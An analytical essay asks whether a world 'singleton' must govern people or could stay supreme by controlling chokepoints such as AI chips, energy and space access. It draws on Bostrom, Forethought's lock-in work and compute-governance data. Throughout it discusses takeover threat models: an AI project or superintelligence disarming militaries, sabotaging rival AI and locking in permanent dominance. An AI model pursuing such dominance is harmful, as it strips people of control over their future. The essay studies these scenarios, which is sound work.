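# Must a singleton govern populations, or only control key resources?

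## What is a singleton, and what would it have to control?

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any person). Writers on the long-run future care about the concept partly because some technologies, such as advanced artificial intelligence, might give one actor a lead that nobody else could close.

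The obvious picture of such an order is a world government, with one body of law, one tax office and one police force. A government of that kind governs populations, which means administering societies from day to day: making and enforcing their laws, taxing them, policing them and choosing their officials. But supremacy and administration are different things. An agency might conceivably stay at the top by holding a few things that every rival needs, such as AI chips, energy, advanced factories and access to space, while the societies beneath it ran their own affairs. (A rival here is any actor, outside or inside the singleton, that could threaten its supremacy.)

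### Two powers that may come apart

According to Bostrom, a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and territorial allocation.

An agency might be able to prevent threats without ruling people, by withholding something that rivals need to build their strength. A chokepoint is a resource, facility or passage that rivals need and cannot easily replace, and that one actor can deny them. A strait that carries all of a country's oil is a chokepoint for that country, but it stops being one once the country has a pipeline around it, even if warships still block the strait.

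Taxation and territorial allocation do sound like ordinary government. But in the same essay, Bostrom says that a superintelligent singleton might be "virtually undetectable in the day-to-day dealings of its inhabitants", subtly enforcing background conditions that guaranteed security or performed some other minimal task. He warns against assuming that a singleton would share the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as micromanaging. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Singleton* similarly says that diverse forms of organisation could flourish inside a singleton as long as they stayed within strict limits.

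A singleton could be a tax authority and still be nearly invisible, partly because the powers to tax and to allocate territory are abilities that it might seldom use. The definition also doesn't specify who pays the tax. A singleton could tax whole societies in exchange for chips or rocket launches, and allocate territory by deciding which society may settle which moon, without needing local officials for either.

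A singleton may still need more than control of key resources. It can't tax individual people until somebody has set up records, assessors and a means of collection. When Bostrom considers how a singleton might become "perpetually stable", he points to surveillance, mind control and other security technologies that could stop internal challenges from emerging. These reach much further into a population than control of chip factories does. Even an undetectable enforcer that interferes with almost nobody might watch everyone.

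One of his odder examples has no central institution. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to favor other followers. If enough agents accept the code and can monitor and enforce compliance, the holdouts may find it in their own interest to join. The code would count as a singleton if it spread to everyone and was prescriptive enough to coordinate the whole world. This order would hold together largely because agents would be worse off if they were excluded, which is also how a chokepoint works.

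Under Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach. So a singleton's control has to extend everywhere a rival could come from, even if it governs nobody there.

### Having a decisive advantage and using it

On the usual account, an agency becomes a singleton by gaining a decisive strategic advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes Bostrom's definition of the term from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". The paper then tightens the definition to require effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents.

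How large a lead an agent needs to dominate the world depends on its opponents. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a dominant power might have to be safe from present and future attack. A state with enough nuclear weapons to ruin every other country does not dominate them if they can ruin it in return.

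An actor can have a decisive strategic advantage without using it to form a singleton. The standard example is the American lead in atomic weapons after 1945. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale recounts that several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union before it could catch up, but the idea never went beyond a strategy exercise. Eisenhower objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." In *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's book, Ben Walker attributes the restraint to "quintessentially human considerations" and suspects that a dominant AI system would face few such barriers.

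It is doubtful that the United States had a decisive advantage. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on the same book, one reader argued that the United States could have won control of the world with its first few bombs and quick replacements. Another replied that the Soviet Union had good air defences and would not have been crippled by losing a few cities, since it had just recovered from losing a huge part of its territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans. The second argument seems stronger. The case still shows that an actor may choose not to use a lead, but it is weak evidence of what the United States could have achieved by using it.

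pimpale proposes a narrower test, built for a world in which AI improves over months and years and not overnight. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has the unilateral ability, and plausibly the political will, to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. The reasoning is that an actor able to do this permanently would eventually come to dominate the world anyway. The test contains nothing about populations, only about who may develop what. It also folds willingness into the definition, on the ground that a weapon an actor would never use hardly counts as an advantage. That is sensible for judging particular weapons, but it blurs something that matters for the present question, because an agency may be able to rule everyone and choose to prohibit one thing.

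Proposals of that limited kind exist. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the holder of a superintelligence could use its advantage to stop all other AI programmes by force. This would take coercion and perhaps a war, but it would not by itself require the holder to run the schools or courts of a country whose AI programmes it had stopped. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) opposes racing for such an advantage, but asks how an actor could gain and use one without violence, and mentions extremely effective persuasion as a possibility.

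### Three arrangements

An agency that has the advantage and decides to keep it could organise the world beneath it in at least three ways.

The most familiar form of control is administration, in which the singleton governs populations in the full sense. Examples would be a world republic that levied an income tax, ran the courts and appointed provincial governors, or a world dictatorship that did the same without elections.

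Under policing, societies govern themselves, and the singleton enforces a short list of prohibitions. Sebastian Hagen, commenting on Grace's post, imagined an AI instructed, in effect, to let human development continue normally but block catastrophes that threatened human survival. If a secret project began to build a dangerous rival AI, the singleton would sabotage the project or contain the result, possibly by interfering only with its hardware and attacking no one. Hagen added that a singleton with a large enough head start in hardware would not need to stop the rival before its release.

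Under input control, the singleton holds certain resources and ignores everything else. For example, an agency might own every factory able to make advanced AI chips and sell the chips in quantities too small to support a rival. It would take no interest in whether the buyers were democracies or monarchies, or whether they were at war with each other.

Policing and input control differ in where the singleton has to look. To police conduct, it must be able to detect violations wherever they could happen, including in any basement. To control an input, it guards the source, which may be only a few mines, plants or launch sites. But input control always requires a ban on building substitutes for the input. Enforcing that ban adds little work if a substitute would need a conspicuous industrial complex. If a clever team could make one in an ordinary building, the singleton has to search ordinary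 buildings, just as it would to police other conduct.

Another commenter on Grace's post suggested that a singleton could be limited to countering abrupt evolutionary changes, such as the rise of ruthlessly efficient clans that crowd out everything else people value. The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered that a singleton with such a limited capacity would not be very important, and that he was not sure what it would even mean. His doubt about the meaning is fair, because a singleton that can stop every clan from becoming too powerful must be able to overpower any of them, even if it acts only for that purpose.

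### Reach and monopoly

Two older ideas, one from sociology and one from political philosophy, make these differences more exact. Michael Mann's *The autonomous power of the state* (1984) separates two things that people mean when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions that a ruling elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to penetrate society and carry out decisions throughout the territory. Mann illustrates the difference with the Red Queen from *Alice*, who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed if the person is at hand. In most historical empires, subjects out of the ruler's sight were fairly safe. Modern democracies are the reverse, with little despotic power and much infrastructural power. Their leaders cannot have people executed on a whim, but their officials can tax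 income at source, which by Mann's account no state could do before about 1850.

The two dimensions give four types of state.

| Type | Despotic power | Infrastructural power | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal | Low | Low | Medieval European states |
| Imperial | High | Low | Assyria, Persia, Rome |
| Bureaucratic | Low | High | Contemporary capitalist democracies |
| Authoritarian | High | High | Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

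Administering the whole world requires high infrastructural power everywhere, whether the rulers are despots or elected. Input control is closest to Mann's imperial type, because the agency decides who receives chips without negotiating with anyone, but has little capacity to reach into the societies that receive them. But Mann's empires could coordinate society only with the help of other power groups, and subjects could escape a ruler by staying out of sight. The hope behind input control is that hiding would not help a rival, who would still have to get chips from the singleton.

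Policing is an awkward case because it requires enough infrastructural power to detect and stop a forbidden project anywhere, but doesn't require collecting taxes or running schools. That power may not stay so narrow. The techniques Mann lists as the basis of infrastructural power, including literacy, standard weights and measures, and fast communication, are general-purpose, and so are most techniques of detection. An apparatus that can find a hidden laboratory can probably find a hidden bank account. Mann also thought that more infrastructural power makes despotic power over individuals more likely. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), a later study of his concepts in the American case, raises the possibility that infrastructural power comes to serve despotic ends, especially in wartime. A policing singleton might therefore hold Bostrom's power over "major features" of its domain without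 having set out to acquire it.

The idea from political philosophy is that a monopoly on force can be separated from protection. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick observed that a state, as usually conceived, claims the sole right to decide who may use force and when, and also protects everyone in its territory. He then imagined an "ultraminimal state" that has the monopoly but protects only those who buy a protection policy. It forbids all use of force except immediate self-defence, and this ban also applies to people who don't buy a policy. If taxes fund vouchers with which everyone can buy one, the ultraminimal state becomes the minimal or "night-watchman" state of classical liberalism.

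Nozick was asking a moral question, whether a state could arise without violating anyone's rights, but his distinction also applies to a singleton. Excluding competitors and serving a population are different jobs, and an agency can do one without the other. A singleton that policed or controlled inputs could do even less than Nozick's ultraminimal state, which still has to suppress private revenge between neighbours. The singleton could ignore revenge, murder and even ordinary wars, so long as none of them produced a rival.

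In another respect, a singleton's task is harder than a state's. Nozick notes that a state can exist even though groups such as the Mafia use force inside its borders without permission, and states survive a good deal of this. A singleton can also survive any number of petty offenders, but it ends if a serious rival succeeds even once. So although its monopoly can be very narrow, it has to be close to perfect within that range.

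### Delaying a rival and preventing one

How close to perfect a singleton's control of a resource must be depends on whether it needs to delay rivals or prevent them permanently. Delay would mean that rivals reach comparable strength years or decades later than they otherwise would. The American atomic lead fell well short of permanent prevention, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

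Bostrom's definition does not quite settle which standard applies. It requires that the agency be able to prevent any threat, but he treats perpetual stability as something a singleton "might" have once formed. An agency that could defeat every challenger for fifty years and then lost that ability would have been a singleton for those fifty years. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats*, a 2018 post on the blog Technically Exists, gives a reason to doubt that an agency could have even the power to prevent any threat. It defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, though the agency may be able to delay it for a finite time. If such threats exist, no agency can literally prevent every threat.

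The gap between the two standards is wider than it looks. Suppose a singleton has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing control of some essential resource to a rival. It then has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century (0.99 to the power of 100) and about a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. If the yearly risk stays constant, however small it is, the singleton has no chance of lasting for ever. To have any chance, it needs the risk to fall fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite total over the whole future.

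Evidence about embargoes, export controls and past monopolies therefore bears much more directly on how long control of a resource can delay rivals than on whether it can stop them permanently. If a country went without some machine for ten years, we learn roughly how long a substitute took to build under the conditions of the time. To argue that control could stop rivals permanently, one would have to show either that no substitute is physically possible or that the leader could keep blocking each new alternative indefinitely, always before a rival completed it.

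## Why might control of a few resources be enough?

The argument for control without government begins with what a rival would have to do. To end a singleton's supremacy, a society would have to destroy the singleton, grow as strong as it is, or move out of its reach and grow strong there. All three are large undertakings, and large undertakings usually need physical things that someone else can withhold. As a list of premises, the argument goes like this:

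1. A rival can end a singleton's supremacy only by destroying it, by matching its strength, or by leaving its reach and building up strength elsewhere.
2. Every way of doing any of these needs at least one input from a short list.
3. The singleton can stop everyone else from getting enough of the inputs on that list.
4. The singleton needs nothing from the societies beneath it that it could get only by governing them.
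5. Premises 2, 3 and 4 stay true as technology changes.

If all five premises are true, the singleton can stay supreme forever without running courts or collecting income tax. If only the first four are true, it is safe only until somebody finds a way to rival it without the resources on the list.

### The dominant institution

Most of the support for premises 1, 3 and 4 comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They ask how long an institution could last in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions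 of years. That would be lock-in, a state in which an important feature of the world becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time.

The argument is about a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic superiority and tries to keep it. It also assumes that this institution can produce any number of AI agents that stay loyal to its goals.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about loyal agents. If the institution can give every essential job to a loyal AI, from commanding the army to generating electricity, nobody can bring it down by going on strike. As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out, outsiders could then harm it only by actively doing something. If this claim, premise 4, holds, the institution only has to stop certain acts and doesn't need people's general obedience.

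They first argue that total control would be enough. The institution could even replace the whole population with loyal agents, though they consider this far more than stability requires. Or it could assign an AI to watch each person, which they think a rich, automated economy could afford. A serious plot would need many suspicious steps, each of which would probably give the plotters away, and the institution could learn from any mistake it noticed. This institution looks a lot like a government. They expect it to need a large internal administration, and they cite China, with close to a fifth of the world's people, as evidence that administration on such a scale is possible.

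They then ask how much less control would be enough. They call this part "more speculative", because guessing the minimum level of control is harder than showing that control is possible. But they describe their broader case, that a dominant institution could prevent disruption, as one of the solid parts of their argument. Anyone who cites them for the view that a singleton could leave most of life alone is relying on the part they are less sure of.

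### What it would have to prevent

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a competing institution of similar economic or military strength, or leaving its domain by colonising uninhabited parts of space.

A society might try to arm itself so heavily that nobody could coerce it. If an institution had a very large military lead, this would be hard to do and easy to detect, even with little surveillance. An attempt to destroy the institution is more worrying. The institution could keep copies of everything important all over the world, so an attacker would have to cause worldwide destruction, but the three writers concede that preventing this might take extensive surveillance. They add that any civilisation that wanted to avoid destruction might need the same surveillance, with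 or without lock-in. That is a fair defence of lock-in, but it doesn't support the claim that controlling a few resources is enough, because if every civilisation has to watch small laboratories, a singleton does too.

Not every weapon of mass destruction would threaten such an institution. A pandemic wouldn't stop one run by AI, since AI doesn't run on biological hardware. The nearest equivalent would be a computer virus, and Finnveden and colleagues propose preventing anyone from engineering one. Hacking is also their main uncertainty about the minimum level of control, because some hacks might cause worldwide problems in a highly centralised world but not in a decentralised one. This is a problem for a singleton that relies on chokepoints, because its power would be concentrated in a few sites and the systems guarding them. A skilled attacker might need little more than ordinary computers.

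The prohibition on leaving might be temporary. Anyone who escaped could build a civilisation that eventually posed a threat, but only if there were still somewhere to build it. Once the institution had sent out its own settlers and held every resource in space that a runaway could reach, it could probably let people leave.

The three writers also suggest that the minimum might include control over the spread of some ideas. They think it fairly likely that a dominant institution could ignore ideas, since a population that disagreed with it couldn't threaten it, but they allow two partial exceptions. The institution's AI agents might stay loyal only if nobody exposed them to certain arguments. The institution might also rely on a weaker kind of AI for its more stable goals, and then have to prevent others from developing a better kind. The second exception seems likely to come up. Elsewhere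 they say that a loyal AI may fail to understand what a much more capable one is doing, so the institution might have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, possibly by banning any AI superior to its own.

If ideas aren't a problem, they say, the institution may only need to be very reliable at preventing extremely destructive capabilities and unauthorised space travel. This shortest list omits competing institutions, presumably because a dominant institution would see one coming. But competitors may be the hardest thing to prevent for a singleton that leaves societies to themselves, because a society can become one just by prospering for a long time, without doing anything as deliberate as making a bomb or launching a colony ship. To prevent that, the singleton has to keep every society's strength well below its own, whatever the source of that strength.

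Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) contains a similar list for a different purpose, keeping the peace while the first artificial superintelligences (ASIs) arrive. His night watchman, named after the minimal state that Nozick discussed, would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and premature claims to space, and would block or audit any AI that could compete with it. It would leave ordinary murders to nation states. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would tell Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the night watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

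The overlap between the two lists slightly supports premise 1, but Neyman developed his proposal during a week's visit to Forethought, so the agreement may not be independent. He also adds duties unrelated to supremacy, such as preventing entrenched authoritarian rule and extortion in negotiations. A singleton that cared only about its own position could drop these duties.

One of Neyman's readers pointed out that war is currently the last resort when negotiations fail, so an enforcer that bans it has to settle what happens instead. This is especially hard for resources in space that nobody owns yet. A much shorter list of prohibitions can therefore still determine who gets what, even if the enforcer didn't intend it.

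All this is an argument for policing. It identifies the acts a singleton would have to stop, but doesn't show whether the singleton could stop them by withholding inputs. Premise 2 has to establish that it could.

### How an agency might reach that position

Bostrom wrote in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could stop others from catching up, "especially in technological areas essential for its security". The emphasis on security suggests a limited kind of control, in which a singleton could let others overtake it in medicine or film-making.

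William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar are more concrete in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note they present as work in progress. If the first project to build AGI sets off a large intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI until it far exceeds human abilities, the project might then quickly automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and outmanoeuvre other actors without force. It might use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop others from developing superintelligence, and it might seize the resources of space and block anyone else from doing the same. They call this list speculative and say that the outcome depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the explosion is.

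They describe the result as a de facto world government, but the actions they list involve very little governing. Disarming others, blocking their AI and closing off space closely match the three prohibitions of Finnveden and colleagues, and none of the listed actions would require the project to make family law or appoint mayors. The project could also choose to give power back, for example by publishing its models.

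Their note also raises a problem for premise 3. Other countries might gain access to the leader's AI, and so keep the balance of power, by threatening war or by threatening to withhold components the leader needs to make chips. Rivals that could withhold these components would hold the chokepoint. An agency that means to rule by controlling inputs must therefore first make sure that no one else controls the inputs it needs. MacAskill and Hadshar think other countries are less likely to keep the balance of power this way if the project is a coalition that includes the whole semiconductor supply chain.

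A reader of *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the LessWrong version of the note, doubted that humans would stay in charge of such a project unless the AGI gave the government tools to prevent AGI from ever appearing again and then deleted itself. That government would have only one prohibition to enforce, but it would no longer have the unlimited loyal agents that make premises 3 and 4 plausible.

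### Choosing the right fraction of the economy

An actor might be able to deny something to everyone without controlling most of the world's economy. In the discussion of Bostrom's book that Katja Grace hosted in 2014, a commenter called diegocaleiro suggested that a "small targeted fraction of the economy" might be more than enough, and gave the armies of all the countries in the northern hemisphere as an example. He was responding to an estimate that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, a requirement he thought too strong.

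The general point is sound, although the example is odd because those armies make up most of the world's military force. An industry's share of income is a poor guide to how much depends on it. If a plant produces one per cent of world output and no advanced weapon can work without its product, its owner has far more than one per cent of the power.

Paul Christiano, replying to diegocaleiro, was sceptical that a small actor could take such a fraction. Even a 1,000-fold increase in productivity would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and he thought others would be more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets by force than to let the firm steal theirs. He thought it more realistic that a small actor would gain control because the resources that matter changed abruptly. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 per cent of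 the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. He thought a slow change wouldn't matter much.

Christiano was explaining how someone might gain a decisive advantage, and his mechanism makes it easier to believe that an actor could get control of a decisive resource. But it also gives a reason to doubt that a singleton's resource would stay decisive, because a later discovery could make another resource more important.

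In his answer, diegocaleiro added that an AI could attack coordination. He said the Italian mafia runs legitimate businesses, controls part of the police, and destroys the nodes through which the rest of the police coordinate. A rival needs coordination as much as it needs electricity, so a singleton might try to prevent coordination too. This would be much more intrusive than guarding a factory, because the singleton would have to know who was organising whom.

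### Every route needs a controlled input

Premise 2 can be stated exactly. A route is a set of inputs that, together, would let a society become a rival. Control of inputs is enough if and only if the singleton controls at least one input on every route.

Suppose a rival could match a singleton only by running powerful AI on advanced chips, supplying the chips with a great deal of electricity, and equipping an army with weapons the AI designs. Because the rival needs all three, the singleton needs to control only whichever is easiest to guard. If it withholds the chips, it can let everyone have as many power stations and arms factories as they like.

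Now suppose that someone learns to do the same work with a very large number of older chips, which many countries can make, by using more electricity. The embargo would still keep everyone from getting advanced chips, but it would no longer prevent a rival from emerging. The singleton could respond by restricting large power supplies, which both methods need. A rival could also attack the singleton's own computer systems, which might require none of these resources.

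| Route | What the rival needs together | If the singleton withholds advanced chips | If it withholds large power supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Advanced chips, much electricity, weapons | Blocked | Blocked |
| Substitute | Many older chips, even more electricity, weapons | Open | Blocked |
| Computer attack | Ordinary computers, an undiscovered flaw | Open | Open |

A singleton has more places to block a route that requires more inputs, but it must block every route open to a rival. Technical progress can change both the number of inputs a route requires and the number of routes, but a society under an embargo will be looking for extra routes.

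Limiting what each society can buy may not be enough, because societies can pool their supplies. Suppose a rival would need 100 units of some input, and the singleton thinks it safe to sell 10 units to each of twelve societies. Together, the twelve would have 120. The singleton must therefore limit what any possible alliance could assemble, including stockpiles from earlier years, or watch for alliances and break them up. Limiting the total means selling much less to everyone, while breaking up alliances brings the singleton closer to managing the politics of the societies beneath it.

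Several imperfect controls can together be reliable. If each of the three inputs on the original route has a one-in-ten chance of leaking to a rival, a singleton that guards one of them fails 10 per cent of the time, and one that guards all three fails 0.1 per cent of the time. But this assumes the leaks are independent. If one security system guards all three inputs, corrupting it could leak them all, and the chance of failure could be close to 10 per cent again.

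A ruler can withhold a decisive weapon for a long time and still have to give up the policy because of someone outside its territory. Finnveden and colleagues mention that Japan, while fairly isolated, almost completely suppressed the use of guns. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the Japanese government had a reason to take up firearms again, presumably because it feared well-armed outsiders. The case is poor evidence that a ruler could withhold a weapon without governing, since Japan's rulers did govern.

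### How long the control would have to hold

Few controls are perfect, so permanence depends on how small the remaining risk is and how it changes over time. If a rival has probability p of getting past the controls each year, independently of other years, the chance that none does so in T years is (1 − p)^T. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the singleton has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, and reducing the risk to 0.1 per cent gives it about the same chance of lasting a millennium.

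| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically none |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | Practically none |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

For a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, a singleton's yearly risk of failure would have to average about one in ten million. No record of success could establish a risk anywhere near that low in a useful time. Even with a yearly risk of 1 per cent, a singleton would survive its first century more than a third of the time, so a century without failure would be weak evidence about the next thousand years.

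The risk also grows with the number of societies that the singleton leaves alone. If there are a hundred, and each has a 0.01 per cent chance per year of becoming a rival, the total risk is about 1 per cent a year. However, the singleton may still stop a society that gets past a control. If some society gets hold of a forbidden input in one year out of ten, and the singleton fails to stop it in time in one such case out of a hundred, the yearly risk is only 0.1 per cent. This second line of defence requires more than control of inputs, because the singleton also needs some way to find the offender and the force to intervene.

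A constant p is an assumption, and there are reasons to expect the risk to fall. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant actor needn't be very stable at first. It could invest enough to expect a few decades of safety, use those decades to prepare for a few centuries, and so on. It could learn from each attempt it noticed. If technology ever reached maturity, with everything important already invented, no new routes would appear.

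A singleton could last for ever if its annual risk of failure fell quickly enough. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every fifty years, the singleton has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting for ever, the same as its chance of lasting a single century at a constant 1 per cent. If the risk halves every ten years, the chance of lasting for ever is about 82 per cent. But if the risk falls too slowly, the singleton is certain to fail eventually. For example, if the risk is one in 100 in the first year, one in 101 in the second, one in 102 in the third and so on, the singleton has only about a 9 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

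The risk could also rise if new technology opens routes faster than the singleton can close them, or if diffusion (the spread of a leader's technology to others by trade, copying, leaks, theft or independent discovery) puts old routes within reach of more societies. Finnveden and colleagues find it implausible that a new technology would let a previously powerless faction overpower a dominant coalition just because the technology suited that faction's values. This seems right for powerless factions, but societies that run their own affairs, keep their own scientists and grow for centuries may not be powerless, and one of them might make an important discovery first.

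Neyman proposes that the night watchman keep improving itself so that it can safely allow others to have better and better AI. The singleton would then maintain a lead over everyone else instead of enforcing a fixed limit on the AI they may have. That might keep the risk low through a long period of technical progress, but only if the singleton can always improve at least as fast as the most successful society under it.

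We also do not know whether the controls cover every route. Perhaps there is a 50 per cent chance that they do and the risk is practically zero, and a 50 per cent chance that they miss one and the risk is 1 per cent a year. The singleton then has about a 68 per cent chance of lasting a century, and about a 50 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, or a million. In this case its survival depends almost entirely on whether the list of inputs is complete, and very little on how well it guards each of them.

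## Can control of AI chips stop rivals from building comparable AI?

Among the inputs a singleton might withhold, writers on AI most often propose compute, which means both the computing power that trains and runs AI systems and the chips that supply it. Training, in which a model learns from data, takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations in one long run. Running the finished model takes far fewer operations per task, but a society that wants a million AI workers has to run a million copies.

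*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. It is detectable, because training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object that its owner can refuse to hand over. It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and operations. Its supply chain is extremely concentrated, with a few companies dominating several of the main steps. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to guard because, unlike chips, they can be copied without limit once stolen.

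Sastry and colleagues were writing about ordinary regulation, and they list concentration of power, the effect a singleton would want, among the risks of controlling compute. They also concede that progress in algorithms and hardware could weaken compute controls, that some dangerous specialised models need little compute, and that controls give their targets a reason to evade them or build a separate supply chain.

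### Who can withhold what

The chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. ASML has restricted exports of its high-end machines to China, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have also tightened their rules on chipmaking technology.

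The next step is fabrication. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading chips. SMIC, its main Chinese counterpart, has to work without EUV. It can still print fairly fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, a technique called multi-patterning, but this is slower and spoils more chips. The consultancy report Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* puts SMIC's limit at the 7-nanometre generation of chips and the early part of the 5-nanometre one. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations.)

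An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of very fast memory beside the processor. South Korean companies make most of it. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, considers this memory the factor that limits production at Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) names both lithography equipment and memory as the hard bottlenecks.

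Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) estimates that the American company Nvidia designed about half of the world's installed AI chips, which provide as much as two thirds of the total computing capacity. Five American companies owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself.

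The United States can therefore deny advanced chips to almost anyone. Its rules reach foreign factories because they cover chips that contain American inputs or technology (Kondi, *Covert Compute*, 2026). But the United States could not make the chips alone. It needs Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory, and the Netherlands could in principle restrict sales of its machines to the United States as it does to China. Control of the supply chain is shared by a coalition whose members do not always agree. In November 2026, American senators were considering a bill that would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access*, 2026). A singleton would have to take over the whole chain, or bind its owners so tightly that none could defect. MacAskill and Hadshar raised this problem about rivals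 who can withhold components.

### How fast the threshold falls

Even if a singleton owned the whole AI chip supply chain and no chips were smuggled, rivals would need less and less compute to reach a fixed level of AI capability, because researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 / g^t operations after t years.

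The table shows the result after five years for several values of g. Its last column assumes that an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts commonly use as a unit, sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training. At that speed, today's run would need about 7,900 H100s for a year.

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after five years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 × 10^24 | About 250 H100s for a year |
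| 3-fold | 4 × 10^23 | About 33 H100s for a year |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10^22 | One H100 for a year |
| 10-fold | 10^21 | One H100 for a month |

These figures somewhat understate the compute a rival would need, because developers also use compute on experiments and failed attempts before the final run. They still show why a fixed limit on chips is a poor long-term barrier. A limit that leaves rivals with a few hundred chips might be safe now but useless in five years. A few dozen chips are also much harder to find than a data centre.

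The answer depends on g, and estimates of it vary a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gathers several measurements. In one, covering 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.3. Because that interval is close to the safety report's range, both probably come from the same study and shouldn't count as independent estimates. For image recognition, the halving time was nine months.

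Researchers have also measured how fast the price of running models, rather than training them, is falling. They tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, using open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download), and removed the part of the decline that came from cheaper hardware. The remaining improvement was 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. So an embargo that limits how many AI workers a rival can run seems to weaken at about the same rate as one that limits training. Compounded over five years, the interval becomes very wide, ranging from about a ninefold cut in the requirement to about a 14,000-fold cut.

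A more direct method gives higher but much less reliable estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls the method quite unreliable because it rests on little data.

Gains from better algorithms may also be smaller for developers with little compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an estimate of 22,000-fold progress over a decade with its own measurements, and concludes that much of the progress exists only at large scale. For someone training with 10^16 operations, a tiny amount, the improvement over the decade might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from better hardware. Progress was also uneven. At 2023 compute levels, the switch from older networks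 called LSTMs to the transformer accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. A singleton that planned for a smooth threefold decline could see almost no decline for years, and then lose its margin because of a single invention.

### The same gains help the leader

Methods that cut the cost of a given AI capability also let the owner of a large data centre do more with the same hardware. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance over time. The performance effect is that every actor, including the richest, gets better performance from the same spending.

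In their notation, performance p is a function of the compute budget b, written p = f(b), where f reflects the state of the art in algorithms. Better algorithms raise f(b) for every b. A rival held to a small budget will therefore eventually pass any fixed level of performance it was kept below, unless progress stops first. But a singleton with a larger budget will stay ahead of the rival if both use the same algorithms, because f(b) is always higher for a larger b.

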